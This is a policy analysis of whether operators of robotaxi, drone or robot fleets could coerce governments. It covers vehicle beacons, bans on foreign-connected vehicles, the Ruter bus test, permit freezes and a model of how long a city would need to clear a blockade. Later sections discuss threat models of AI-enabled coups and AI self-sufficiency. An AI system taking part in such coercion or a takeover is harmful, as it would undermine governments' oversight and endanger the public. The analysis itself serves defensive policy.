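Legal authority alone wouldn't enable the police to stop fifty drones in three minutes. Jamming the control link does little against a drone that needs no pilot, and a drone shot down over a city may land on someone. The police would have a better chance at the launch sites, where they could prevent a second wave. They could also order the company to recall its drones, but that would help only if a rogue employee had launched them.

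### A beacon for cars and ground robots

Driverless cars and ground robots have no equivalent of Remote ID. A robotaxi has a number plate and usually a company logo, so people can identify it on sight, but an American city has no public signal that would show two hundred of them converging on its council building. China's live map of test cars comes closest, but it is only for officials.

Vermeer and colleagues propose a status beacon that would signal a robot's location and condition to people, other robots and authorized monitoring systems nearby. Warehouse robots might use lights and sounds, while cars and drones might use a radio signal. The beacon is meant to confirm that an approaching robot is harmless.

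Police can't rely on the status a beacon reports if the robot's owner is the threat. A firm's software could report "normal operation" while its car drove to a blockade, and in a sense the report would be true, because the car would be following the firm's instructions. Location is more useful than status because police can check it by looking.

The beacon should therefore be separate from the driving computer, with its own satellite receiver. European lorries already carry a comparable device, the tachograph, which is sealed and records the lorry's speed and its driver's hours. Approved workshops inspect it every two years, and the newest models let police query a passing lorry by radio for signs of tampering. Some drivers still cheat, but tampering with sealed beacons across a whole fleet would be slow, as it would be with separate brake circuits.

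Privacy is the main objection. If anyone could read the beacon, a stalker could follow a passenger home, so the car should broadcast a changing code that only officials can link to a vehicle. Officials could abuse that access, as some police have done with number-plate cameras. A city could avoid much of this by counting cars per block and looking up individual vehicles only with a warrant.

It might be simpler to require operators to send their cars' locations to the city. Los Angeles has required this of rental scooter companies, and in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the policy. But the data would come from the operators' own servers, so the city would need beacons or street cameras to check it.

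Early warning is more useful against cars than against drones. A robotaxi averaging 25 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover 5 km, and police can close a street with two patrol cars and no special legal powers. If police were alerted when the number of robotaxis near a parliament rose far above normal, they might block the approaches before most of the two hundred cars arrived. The resulting jam would be several streets from the gates.

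## Restrictions on foreign-controlled vehicles, drones and robots

Governments treat foreign control of machines as a security problem largely because their police have less power over companies abroad. If a domestic robotaxi firm blockaded a parliament, police could raid its depots and arrest its managers the same day, but they could not do this to a company on another continent that stopped its customers' cars with a software update. Governments have restricted foreign cars, drones and robots without proof that a maker had misused its access.

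### The American rule on connected vehicles

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from new cars. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule and the reasons for it in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The ban covers both hardware and software in a car's connectivity system, meaning the modem, antennas and other parts that exchange data with the outside world by radio, but only software in its automated driving system.

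The bureau had considered a longer list that included battery management and driver assistance, but narrowed it after companies objected. It also left out lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless cars use. It accepted that Chinese lidar posed some risk, but reasoned that a sensor can send data out of the car only through the connectivity system.

The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary (2025). A carmaker with close enough links to China or Russia can't sell new connected cars from model year 2027 onwards, even if it builds them in the United States. Other carmakers and importers must certify each year that they comply.

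The final rule is stricter on robotaxis than the draft was. It bars firms with Chinese or Russian links from offering commercial services with driverless cars, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide therefore can't run their own robotaxi services in American cities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule on connected vehicles exempts those over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), such as lorries and buses, although its 2024 proposal covered all wheeled vehicles on public roads. Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025) reports that the bureau cited the complexity of the supply chain and promised a separate rule, which it does not seem to have issued. This is an odd gap in a rule about remote manipulation, because a bus is harder to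 tow than a car and can do more damage.

The bureau feared that China or Russia could use a supplier's access to take data from cars or to control them remotely. In one of its examples, an update to the driving software opens a door while the car is moving. It also noted that the neural networks in this software are hard to inspect.

The bureau singled out China mostly for legal reasons. Chinese laws require companies to help the security services on request and often forbid them to reveal the request. Carmakers must also report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, which gives the state a stock of flaws it could exploit. The bureau was therefore worried mainly that a foreign government would commandeer a company's access to vehicles, perhaps against the company's wishes. It gave much less attention to the risk that carmakers would misuse that access on their own initiative.

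### A wider ban before Congress

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would put most of this rule into law and extend it to Iran and North Korea. The version that a Senate committee approved in July 2026 could also ban cars from any maker more than 15% owned by Chinese entities, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026). That threatened Mercedes-Benz, because two Chinese shareholders have long held nearly a fifth of it between them. Negotiators then revised the bill, and Mercedes now supports it (*Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US*, Claims Journal, 2026).

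The bill is not yet law. The House of Representatives may vote on it in the week of 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the House text would restrict vehicles mainly designed or made in the four countries. Fines would start at $1.5 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The restrictions would lapse after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them.

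Waymo could be among the firms affected. Zeekr, part of the Chinese group Geely, builds the body of Waymo's Ojai in China, and Waymo adds its own driving system in the United States. Waymo has said that the cars arrive without any data connection to Zeekr. If that is right, Zeekr cannot control them remotely, and stopping the imports would do little to prevent remote manipulation. The House text might still block the imports, because it would restrict vehicles based on where they are built as well as who supplies their software.

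### Drones and humanoids

The American restrictions on drones are broader still. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped authorising new foreign-made drones and their critical components. Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026) explains that owners can keep flying drones they already have, and shops can keep selling previously approved models. The existing stock of foreign drones will therefore shrink only as those drones wear out.

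The listing applies to every foreign country, including American allies. It even covers drones that American-owned companies build abroad, according to Pillsbury, so it depends mainly on where drones are made and only partly on who controls them. In January 2026 the FCC exempted models on the Blue UAS list, the military's list of vetted drones, but only until 1 January 2027 (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components*, 2026).

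The Chinese drone maker DJI faces extra restrictions and has fought the government in court. In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the Pentagon's decision to label DJI a Chinese military company. The judge accepted that DJI's technology had substantial military uses, but rejected the Pentagon's argument that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company. DJI appealed. The ruling shows that even a government with intelligence agencies can struggle to prove who controls a firm.

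There is apparently no general ban on foreign-controlled humanoids, but restrictions have been proposed. In March 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other adversaries. Vermeer and colleagues fear that China could use its firms' robots for spying and sabotage, and suggest that the United States consider ways to defend its own robot makers.

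Humanoid robots are still rare, so restricting them now would disrupt few people. Their rarity also means there is little evidence about how a Chinese maker would treat a large American fleet.

### Parking bans in Europe, Israel and China

Several armed forces have restricted Chinese cars or cars with Chinese components. In 2025 British newspapers reported that the Ministry of Defence had told staff at some sensitive sites to park cars with Chinese components at a distance. Israel's army began withdrawing about 700 Chinese-made cars from its officers that November. In early 2026 Poland barred Chinese cars from its military sites. The US Senate's defence bill for 2027 contains a similar ban, according to Peters, Fischer and Reinstein (2026).

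China was the first to impose such restrictions, on the American company Tesla. In 2021 the Chinese military barred Teslas from some of its bases and housing compounds because of the cars' cameras. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. In 2022 the resort of Beidaihe barred Teslas for about two months around the Communist Party leaders' summer meeting. Some local authorities lifted their restrictions in 2024, after a Chinese industry body found that Tesla's Shanghai-built cars met the country's data rules.

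These bans protect secrets, but they would not prevent a foreign maker from stopping its cars on the road outside the gate. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader law that would let the EU require companies in critical sectors to stop using parts from high-risk foreign suppliers. The law might cover connected vehicles, among other products.

### Ruter's test of two buses

The best public evidence that a foreign maker could disable a fleet comes from Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo. In 2025 it had experts examine two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain: a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The test, called "Lion Cage", took place in a mine at Sandvika, according to Bus-News' *Norway Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*.

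Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so nobody could use them to send video abroad. But Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. This gave it access to the controls for the battery and power supply, so "in theory" it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates wirelessly.

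The experts also found security flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. Before the provider fixed the flaws, an outsider might have been able to exploit the access Yutong needed for maintenance.

About 850 Yutong buses run in Norway, according to EVMagz. Ruter tested only one, but Yutong's maintenance system presumably works similarly on the others. If Yutong stopped them all, passengers would be stranded and some roads would close. Norway would have to find a way to restart the buses or tow them, and it could arrest a Yutong executive only if one were in the country.

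Yutong said it encrypts the data from its buses, stores it in Germany and uses it only for maintenance and improvement (Fortune, 2025). This answers the concern about spying but not the more serious finding, that the buses could be stopped remotely.

The choice of buses limits what the test can show about Chinese makers in particular. The Yutong and the VDL differed in age and update method as well as their makers' nationality. A new European bus with wireless updates might well have given its maker the same access. To isolate the effect of nationality, Ruter would have needed to compare buses with similar update systems.

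Some later accounts overstate Ruter's findings. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote that Ruter had concluded the buses posed a national security risk. Ruter described access that someone could exploit and reported no attempt by Yutong to do so.

Ruter's remedy is more useful than a ban for a city that already owns the buses. The Yutong bus has a single connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can disconnect the bus fairly easily. It can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before the bus receives them. This works because the operator and the maker are separate companies, and the operator has a reason to check the maker's work. Ruter warns that newer buses will be harder to isolate because their systems are more tightly integrated.

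### What companies can do and what they have done

Security researchers have found similar access in commercial robots. In 2025 two researchers reported that an older Unitree robot dog connected to an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right credentials could have controlled the robot and looked through its cameras. Unitree blamed a security failure in an outside service and said newer models weren't affected. The same year, the security firm Alias Robotics reported that a Unitree humanoid sent information about its condition to servers in China every few minutes without notifying its owner.

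Neither finding establishes why the connection was there. A company might build much the same connection to fix customers' robots cheaply or to spy on those customers. Careless engineering is common in robots from every country and is enough to explain most of what researchers have found.

It is therefore worth comparing what companies have been able to do with what they have reportedly done.

| Company | Machines | Access | Reported use against a customer or user |
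|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong, China | Buses | Power controls, over the mobile network | None |
| Unitree, China | Robot dogs | Remote connection that the documentation left out | None |
| SpaceX, United States | Devices that rely on Starlink | Coverage, area by area | Refused coverage near Crimea; reported shutdown near Beryslav, which SpaceX disputes |
| Newag, Poland | Trains | Software on board | Alleged locks after rivals' repairs, which Newag denies |

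The Chinese companies on this short list have access to their products, but only the Western ones have been accused of disabling theirs. Deye, another Chinese company, complicates that pattern. In November 2024 its solar inverters stopped working for some customers in the United States, apparently because of a commercial dispute over who could sell them there. Deye said an automatic check was responsible, not a person switching them off. Like Newag's alleged locks, the shutdown looks more like a company protecting its sales than a government preparing for war.

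The lack of a known attack through Chinese vehicles is only mildly reassuring. A government that planned to disable foreign cars in a war would have good reason not to do it beforehand, since the first use would reveal the method and probably get the cars banned. But we would also expect no attacks if China had no such plan, so evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence or China's behaviour towards other infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies partly on that behaviour, citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that gained access to American infrastructure networks and could use that access to disrupt them later.

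China also plans to require new vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). The stated purpose is safety, and regulators elsewhere might welcome a quick way to disable a dangerous feature. But if the same equipment stayed in exported cars, it would give the maker the kind of access that worries American officials.

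### Protectionism, cost and weak evidence

Critics can support the charge of protectionism largely with the sponsors' own statements. When Representative John Moolenaar announced the December deal, he called Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices", but he began with the future of American manufacturing. Senator Bernie Moreno called them "automotive fentanyl", and Representative Debbie Dingell spoke mainly about jobs and unfair competition. All three statements are in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, also begins its findings with the car industry's importance to the economy.

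A security risk can be real even if the rule against it has a protectionist motive. The details of a rule are better evidence of its purpose than its sponsors' speeches. The 2025 vehicle rule looks like a real security measure, because the bureau restricted only the systems that could give someone remote access to a car and left out other Chinese parts that compete with American ones. The drone listing looks more protectionist, because it covers allies' drones and the FCC (2025) promised in the heading of its announcement to "unleash American drone dominance".

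The costs fall partly on domestic firms. Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate what the Senate bill would cost companies. Defenders of the restrictions can reply that replacing technology gets more expensive the longer a country waits, and that permits and late deadlines reduce the costs to firms. Those concessions also keep more of the suspect equipment in use for longer.

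One organization told the bureau that the threats were hypothetical and that Chinese firms had reason not to exploit weaknesses in cars, because doing so could start a conflict. The bureau admitted that many of the risks were "forward-looking" but said it wanted to act before anyone could exploit the weaknesses. It added that China or Russia might decide the strategic benefit was worth a conflict.

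That is a reasonable basis for precautions, since a government can't replace millions of cars in the week before a war, but it is a weaker basis for choosing a ban over something like Ruter's firewall. The bureau's argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any company that can update a machine could one day misuse it.

### Does the same reasoning apply to domestic firms?

The technical half of the bureau's argument is that whoever supplies a car's driving software can change what the car does, and that outsiders have trouble checking the software. This applies to Waymo at least as well as to a Chinese carmaker. Waymo also owns its cars, decides where they go and employs the people who help them when they get stuck. A Chinese carmaker that sold cars to American families would do none of these things, and its customers might notice a strange update and complain. Waymo has no separate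 operator to inspect its updates the way Ruter plans to inspect Yutong's.

Domestic firms differ in their legal position. An American court can order Waymo to move its cars, fine it if it refuses and jail managers who defy the order. Police can enter its depots. The American government can also make secret demands of companies, but the companies can challenge them before a judge. According to the bureau, firms operating in China say publicly that China's security and data laws don't face the same degree of judicial scrutiny.

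However, courts and police mostly act after the harm is done. They would deter executives who expected to keep living and doing business in the country, but they wouldn't clear the streets in the first hours of a blockade. They might also be slower to act against a firm with allies in government. In early 2025 Musk led a federal cost-cutting drive while running Tesla, and the cuts removed some of the NHTSA staff who worked on automated vehicles. A foreign carmaker's chief executive would never have had such an opportunity to weaken the company's regulator, though there is no proof that Musk meant to do so.

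A domestic fleet is within the government's reach, which should change the remedy more than the level of scrutiny. Banning the fleet because its owner might misuse it would be excessive when inspectors can visit the depots and a regulator can demand the software, but officials have to use these powers. The United States bans Chinese-linked connectivity software from new cars starting with model year 2027, yet it doesn't require Waymo to show anyone a routine update before sending it to the whole fleet.

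The 2025 rule can't simply be extended to fill this gap. The bureau issued it under emergency powers that address foreign threats and cover property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Rules for domestic fleets would have to come from vehicle-safety law, state permits or a new act of Congress. The UN cybersecurity rules show that a regulator can set requirements for every maker regardless of nationality, though those rules are based on the assumption that the attacker is someone other than the maker.

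Excluding foreign operators can increase a domestic firm's leverage. A robotaxi company's threat to leave a city is weaker if another company can take over, and three of the six largest robotaxi operators are Chinese. The ban may still be worthwhile, but it makes competition among the remaining American firms more important.

Every operator is also foreign in any country but its own. Ukraine depended on an American company for its connection near Crimea, and Britain will depend on one for any Waymo that carries passengers in London. British police could close the London depots and arrest the local managers, but most of the engineers who write the software and send out updates would be in California.

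## Whether a firm could gain power over a government with its fleet

If police closed Waymo's London depots, its cars there would stop within a day or so because they would have nowhere to charge, even though the police couldn't reach the engineers in California. The argument's fourth premise, endurance, is that a fleet could keep running under this kind of pressure. The fifth, payoff, is that the firm would gain something it couldn't get more easily by lawful means. Both premises are weak today for a company acting alone against a working government, though they get stronger if the government hesitates.

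### What others can cut off

A robotaxi firm writes its own software but relies on other people for most of what keeps the cars running.

| What the fleet needs | Who can cut it off | How soon the service would suffer | Effect on cars already blocking a street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Regulators | The same day, if the firm obeys | None |
| Charging and depots | Police, landlords, electricity companies | About a day | None, except that flat cars can't drive away |
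| Mobile network | The phone company | Minutes | Might freeze them in place |
| Maps | Usually nobody, if the firm makes its own | Months, as streets change | None |
| Spare parts | Suppliers, customs officers | Weeks or months | None |
| Insurance | Insurers | At once, if the firm obeys the law | None |
| Bank accounts | Banks, usually on official orders | Days, as wages and bills fall due | None |
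| Staff | The staff themselves, or police who arrest them | Hours | None, unless they were about to move the cars |

Most of these measures would ruin the firm but would not move cars already blocking a junction, which can stay there without a permit, insurance or spare parts. Only the firm or a tow truck could clear the street the same day, though cutting off supplies would stop the fleet from returning later in the week.

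Disconnecting the cars could even make a blockade worse. Baidu's cars in Wuhan apparently stopped where they were because they had lost their connection, so if police had the phone company cut off a moving fleet, the stopped cars might block the roads. Police could safely disconnect the fleet only while the cars were in their depots.

Permits are the strongest lever against a firm that wants to stay in business, because a state can withdraw a permit much faster than a firm can get one. In California, the DMV decides whether a firm's cars may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the firm may charge for rides. Huneycutt records that Waymo filed its latest request with the commission on 28 January 2026 and got approval on 14 August. The DMV's freeway ban that November took effect the day the agency changed Waymo's permit.

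### China's permit freeze

After the Wuhan outage, three Chinese agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis, and in April 2026 China stopped issuing new driverless permits. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

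The freeze hurt Pony.ai and WeRide, which had done nothing wrong. Their shares fell by around 2% on the day of the news, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. But both rivals said their existing services were running normally. Baidu was the only firm that had to take working cars off the road, and it had to do so just in Wuhan.

By late July some cities were issuing permits again. This followed an industry-wide safety review that ended in late June, according to a later Bloomberg report, republished by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits let the software company Momenta run trials in Shenzhen. On 3 August Ifeng reported that Baidu's cars were taking bookings in three Wuhan districts, about four months after they had stopped. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according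 to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

China had frozen permits before. In late 2024 it stopped approvals for several months to calm Wuhan residents who feared that Baidu's cars would take taxi drivers' jobs. The government did not need a technical failure to justify that freeze. Both freezes ended within months, probably because Beijing wants its robotaxi industry to beat America's. That goal gives Chinese firms some influence over the government that does not depend on blocking roads.

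### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that kept entering construction zones, and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with trained staff in the cars.

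The agency had reason to be impatient, because earlier corrective measures had not kept Waymo's cars out of construction zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo had already left the freeways in May over similar incidents. At the end of July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company was about to return with new software.

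Waymo then went further than the DMV had asked and stopped using freeways outside California too, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company said it did this to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The sacrifice was limited, since Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto.

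In both countries, officials only had to change a permission. The companies complied using their own software and staff, and nobody had to tow a car. Waymo had strong reasons to obey because it needs regulators' goodwill to quintuple its fleet, which it plans to do partly with borrowed money.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi firm, is the closest example of an uncooperative operator. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California's DMV suspended its permits and accused it of not showing officials the full video. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. It has lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Yet Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days of the suspension.

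No robotaxi firm seems to have openly defied an order to stop. The two cases therefore show that governments can control a firm that hopes to keep operating, but not how quickly a government could physically stop a fleet whose owner no longer had that hope.

### One city with 1,000 robotaxis

Suppose a firm uses 1,000 robotaxis to block a city until the council repeals a law. The figures below are assumptions chosen to be plausible for a large American city.

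If four cars close a four-lane street, 1,000 cars can close 250 streets. A square district two kilometres on each side, with a street every 100 metres, has about 80 entrances. The firm could seal it with 320 cars and have 680 left for bridges and main roads.

The batteries would last about a day. If each parked car has 60 kWh left and uses 2 kW for its computers, sensors and heating, its battery will last 60 ÷ 2 = 30 hours. At 4 kW it will last 15 hours. The firm could extend this by switching most systems off. A car with a flat battery still blocks the street, so battery life only limits how long the firm can credibly offer to drive the cars away.

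The time the city needs to clear the streets is

hours = delay + cars ÷ (tow trucks × cars each truck moves per hour).

With no delay, 50 trucks that each tow two cars an hour would clear all 1,000 cars in 1,000 ÷ (50 × 2) = 10 hours. Traffic would start to move sooner, because towing one car from each line opens a lane. That takes 250 tows, or two and a half hours.

The police would need 150 officers, two with each of 50 tow trucks and another 50 who could shut five depots. A big city can usually find that many within a few hours, and there would be no one in the cars to resist them.

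The firm would lose about $400,000 a day in fares if each car normally makes 20 trips at $20 each, which is close to the rate that Waymo's Californian figures imply. Losing the 1,000 impounded cars would cost it $100 million, at $100,000 each. Losing the state's permission to operate would cost even more. Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County before its 2026 expansion, according to CBS News. At $20 a ride, those are worth at least $240 million a year.

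Delay is the hardest assumption to set, but there is a real example from Ottawa, where several hundred lorries blocked the city centre in early 2022 in protest against Canada's Covid rules. Many towing companies refused to help clear them, partly because lorry drivers were their customers. On 14 February the federal government invoked emergency powers, which let it compel towing companies to work and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Police began to clear the lorries in earnest on 18 February, about 20 days after the main convoy arrived, and cleared the centre in about three days. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the government had not been justified in using those powers.

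| Change to the example | Hours to clear every car |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 500 cars | 5 |
| 2,000 cars | 20 |
| 100 tow trucks | 5 |
| 10 tow trucks | 50 |
| Each truck moves one car an hour | 20 |
| The city waits three days before towing | 82 |
| The city waits 20 days, as Ottawa did | 490 |

The time it takes to clear the vehicles depends most on how willing the authorities are to act, and then on how many tow trucks come. Doubling the fleet adds only ten hours, and battery size makes no difference.

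Police would probably move faster against robotaxis than they did in Ottawa, where people were living in the lorries, some of them with children. Removing empty cars would not risk injuring drivers or lead to news footage of families being removed. But towing companies might hesitate again, because a robotaxi operator often needs cars towed and could be one of their best customers. A city that has no contract with them may learn of this problem only when the blockade begins.

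### Lobbying, suing and leaving

Even if a firm blocked a city's streets with its cars and forced the council to repeal a law, the gain might not last. The council could pass the law again within days, once police had impounded the cars and detained the firm's managers.

Lawful pressure can win a firm much more than coercion with its fleet. In August 2020 a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Both said they would have to suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold hours before they were due to stop. That November the two companies and several delivery firms spent about $200 million on a ballot measure that exempted them from the rule. It passed with nearly 59% of the vote, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. The companies used litigation, a threat to leave and a political campaign, and did not lose their cars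 or customers or see anyone jailed.

A firm's choice between the two approaches can be written as a comparison of expected gains. Suppose a concession is worth G to the firm. Lobbying costs L and succeeds with probability q, while a blockade costs B and succeeds with probability p. The blockade is the better choice only if

pG − B > qG − L, or (p − q)G > B − L.

A blockade costs more than most lobbying campaigns, so it has to be more likely to succeed to be worth choosing, however valuable the concession. If the concession is worth $1 billion, a lobbying campaign costs $20 million, and a blockade costs $340 million in impounded cars and one year's lost fares, the blockade has to be 32 percentage points more likely to succeed than the campaign. Even leaving out the risk of prison sentences, it is hard to think of a dispute in which an ordinary firm could expect that.

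A firm has much less to lose from a blockade if the government has already decided to break it up or close it, because lobbying is unlikely to work and the firm will lose its permits whatever it does. In the scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, the chief executive turns to force at just this point. A government that plans to shut down a large operator should therefore get most of the cars into depots before it announces the final decision.

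Leaving a market is legal and easier than a blockade, but it puts pressure on a government only if people miss the service. When Uber and Lyft left Austin, the city managed without them, and the companies got the law they wanted from the state legislature instead.

### How slowly robots improve

Sceptics can add that fleets are unlikely to get much stronger than this for a while. The six largest robotaxi fleets have perhaps 12,000 cars between them, spread across dozens of cities, and most other machines are too weak or too specialised to replace the cars.

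In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems and robots could keep themselves going without any human labour, from mining to chip-making. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, and his middle estimate is 50 years.

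A firm could coerce a city with far less independence than that, but Lee's reasons also bear on whether a robot force could hold out. He notes that a prototype runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week, somebody has to keep replacing it. Lee also expects companies to go on using cheap, specialised robots for most of a job and paying a person to do the rest. A firm with such robots would depend on its mechanics for years, and a strike could disable its force within weeks.

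Lee's best example is Starship, whose delivery robots worked well six years before the discussion and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown much larger, but most pavements still have no Starship robots, apparently more because of repairs, labour and thin profits than because the technology is lacking.

Cotra replies that the main weakness of humanoids may be their software. If so, better software could make many robots useful at once, including some already built. Where coercion is the concern, this would be more worrying than steady growth, because a fleet's capacity could jump without any new machines for regulators to count.

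Waymo's history partly supports each of them. Google began the project in 2009 and took about 17 years to reach 4,000 cars, the slow progress Lee describes. Waymo now plans to add four times that number in little more than a year. Lee is probably right about the next few years, since humanoids still have poor hands and short battery lives, but he focuses more on when growth will start than on how fast it will be afterwards.

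The cost of running the robots will affect this too. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. At the lower price, firms would have ordinary commercial reasons to own millions.

### Coups by small forces

One reason for concern is that governments have fallen to forces much weaker than their armies. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in his book *Seizing Power*. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the Forethought report on coups, summarises the explanation in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Most soldiers want to avoid killing their compatriots and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince everyone that they have already won. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and let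 the lack of opposition confirm it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, as long as those soldiers didn't know how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

A taxi company can't seize power alone, because no soldier would believe that the army had gone over to it. But it could help officers who were already plotting a coup. Blocking the roads around a capital with its cars for ten hours wouldn't defeat the state, but it may delay loyal troops long enough for the plotters to declare victory. The blockade might also look like another software failure at first, and Davidson and colleagues list confusion about what is happening among the reasons armies fail to intervene. An alliance with a faction inside the state is therefore the most serious danger from fleets of roughly today's size.

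Small forces can also lose quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba, as a successful coup in 1963. The coup took place in February 1964, and although the plotters had kept Gabon's own forces out of the fight, French paratroopers restored M'Ba within about two days.

The risk also depends on the kind of state. Countries that hold rigged elections may be especially prone to coups, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*. Electoral legitimacy protects full democracies, while strict autocracies rely on repression and patronage. Most robotaxis now operate in the United States, China and the Gulf monarchies, which are not typical of the vulnerable group. Davidson agrees that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but he thinks they do less well against elected leaders who remove the limits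 on their own power. A firm allied with such a leader might not need a blockade, because the police would be on its side. It could instead help the leader by providing surveillance and selectively refusing service.

A government can also be too divided to act. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robotics companies have machines that mine, manufacture and build more machines by 2029, while politicians argue over whether to back the companies or the army. Its timeline already looks too early, since it has AI companies automating most of their own research in 2025. The political division is more believable, given that Canada's governments and police took nearly three weeks to agree on how to deal with a few hundred lorries.

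Dependence on one operator would make it harder for the state to use its strongest power over that operator, which is suspending its permit. California could easily ban Waymo from freeways because passengers could still ride on ordinary streets or travel another way. If one firm carried half of a city's workers, suspending its permit would strand nurses, teachers and some of the regulator's own staff. The Assembly's analysis describes Waymo as the only driverless firm with a deployment permit in California, so the state already has only one such operator, but it doesn't depend on Waymo because most Californians still drive.

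Very rapid growth could give a company power that doesn't depend on coercion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a company at the technological frontier might expand its industry very quickly, and that a temporary lead could be enough to shape national and international regulation. This is a good reason to worry about powerful companies but a weaker reason to worry about their fleets, because a firm that can write the regulations has no need to use its vehicles to coerce regulators.

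### Measures that would change the answer

Officials could track several of these conditions. The thresholds in the table are rough judgments, and crossing one should prompt a review rather than a ban.

| What to measure | Present position | Reason to think again |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed to tow every robotaxi in a city | About 12 for San Francisco, on the assumptions above | More than 72 |
| Time from the start of a blockade to the first tow | Unknown for robotaxis; about 20 days in Ottawa | More than 24 hours |
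| One operator's share of a city's journeys | Small in American cities | More than a third |
| General-purpose robots that one firm runs in a city's public places | No firm is known to run hundreds | More than the number of police on duty, with batteries that last a full shift |
| Staff needed to keep 1,000 machines working for a month | Firms don't publish it | Fewer than ten |
| Share of a country's armed robots and drones that one supplier could control | Varies, and often secret | More than a tenth |

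The 72-hour limit is based on how long a city can cope, since many shops and hospitals hold only a few days' fresh supplies. The last threshold comes from Davidson's view that a tenth of a force can be enough if the rest does nothing. To keep any supplier below that threshold, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

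The number of staff a fleet needs may be the most useful early sign of a change in its endurance. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people it takes to keep AI systems running, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced helpers could be enough to do it. Similarly, a firm that needs 500 mechanics to maintain its fleet in a city has to worry about what they think of its plans, but one that needs five could choose them for their loyalty.

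The number of available tow trucks is the easiest thing to check. A city could call its towing companies one night without warning, ask each to send every truck it had, and count how many arrived by morning.
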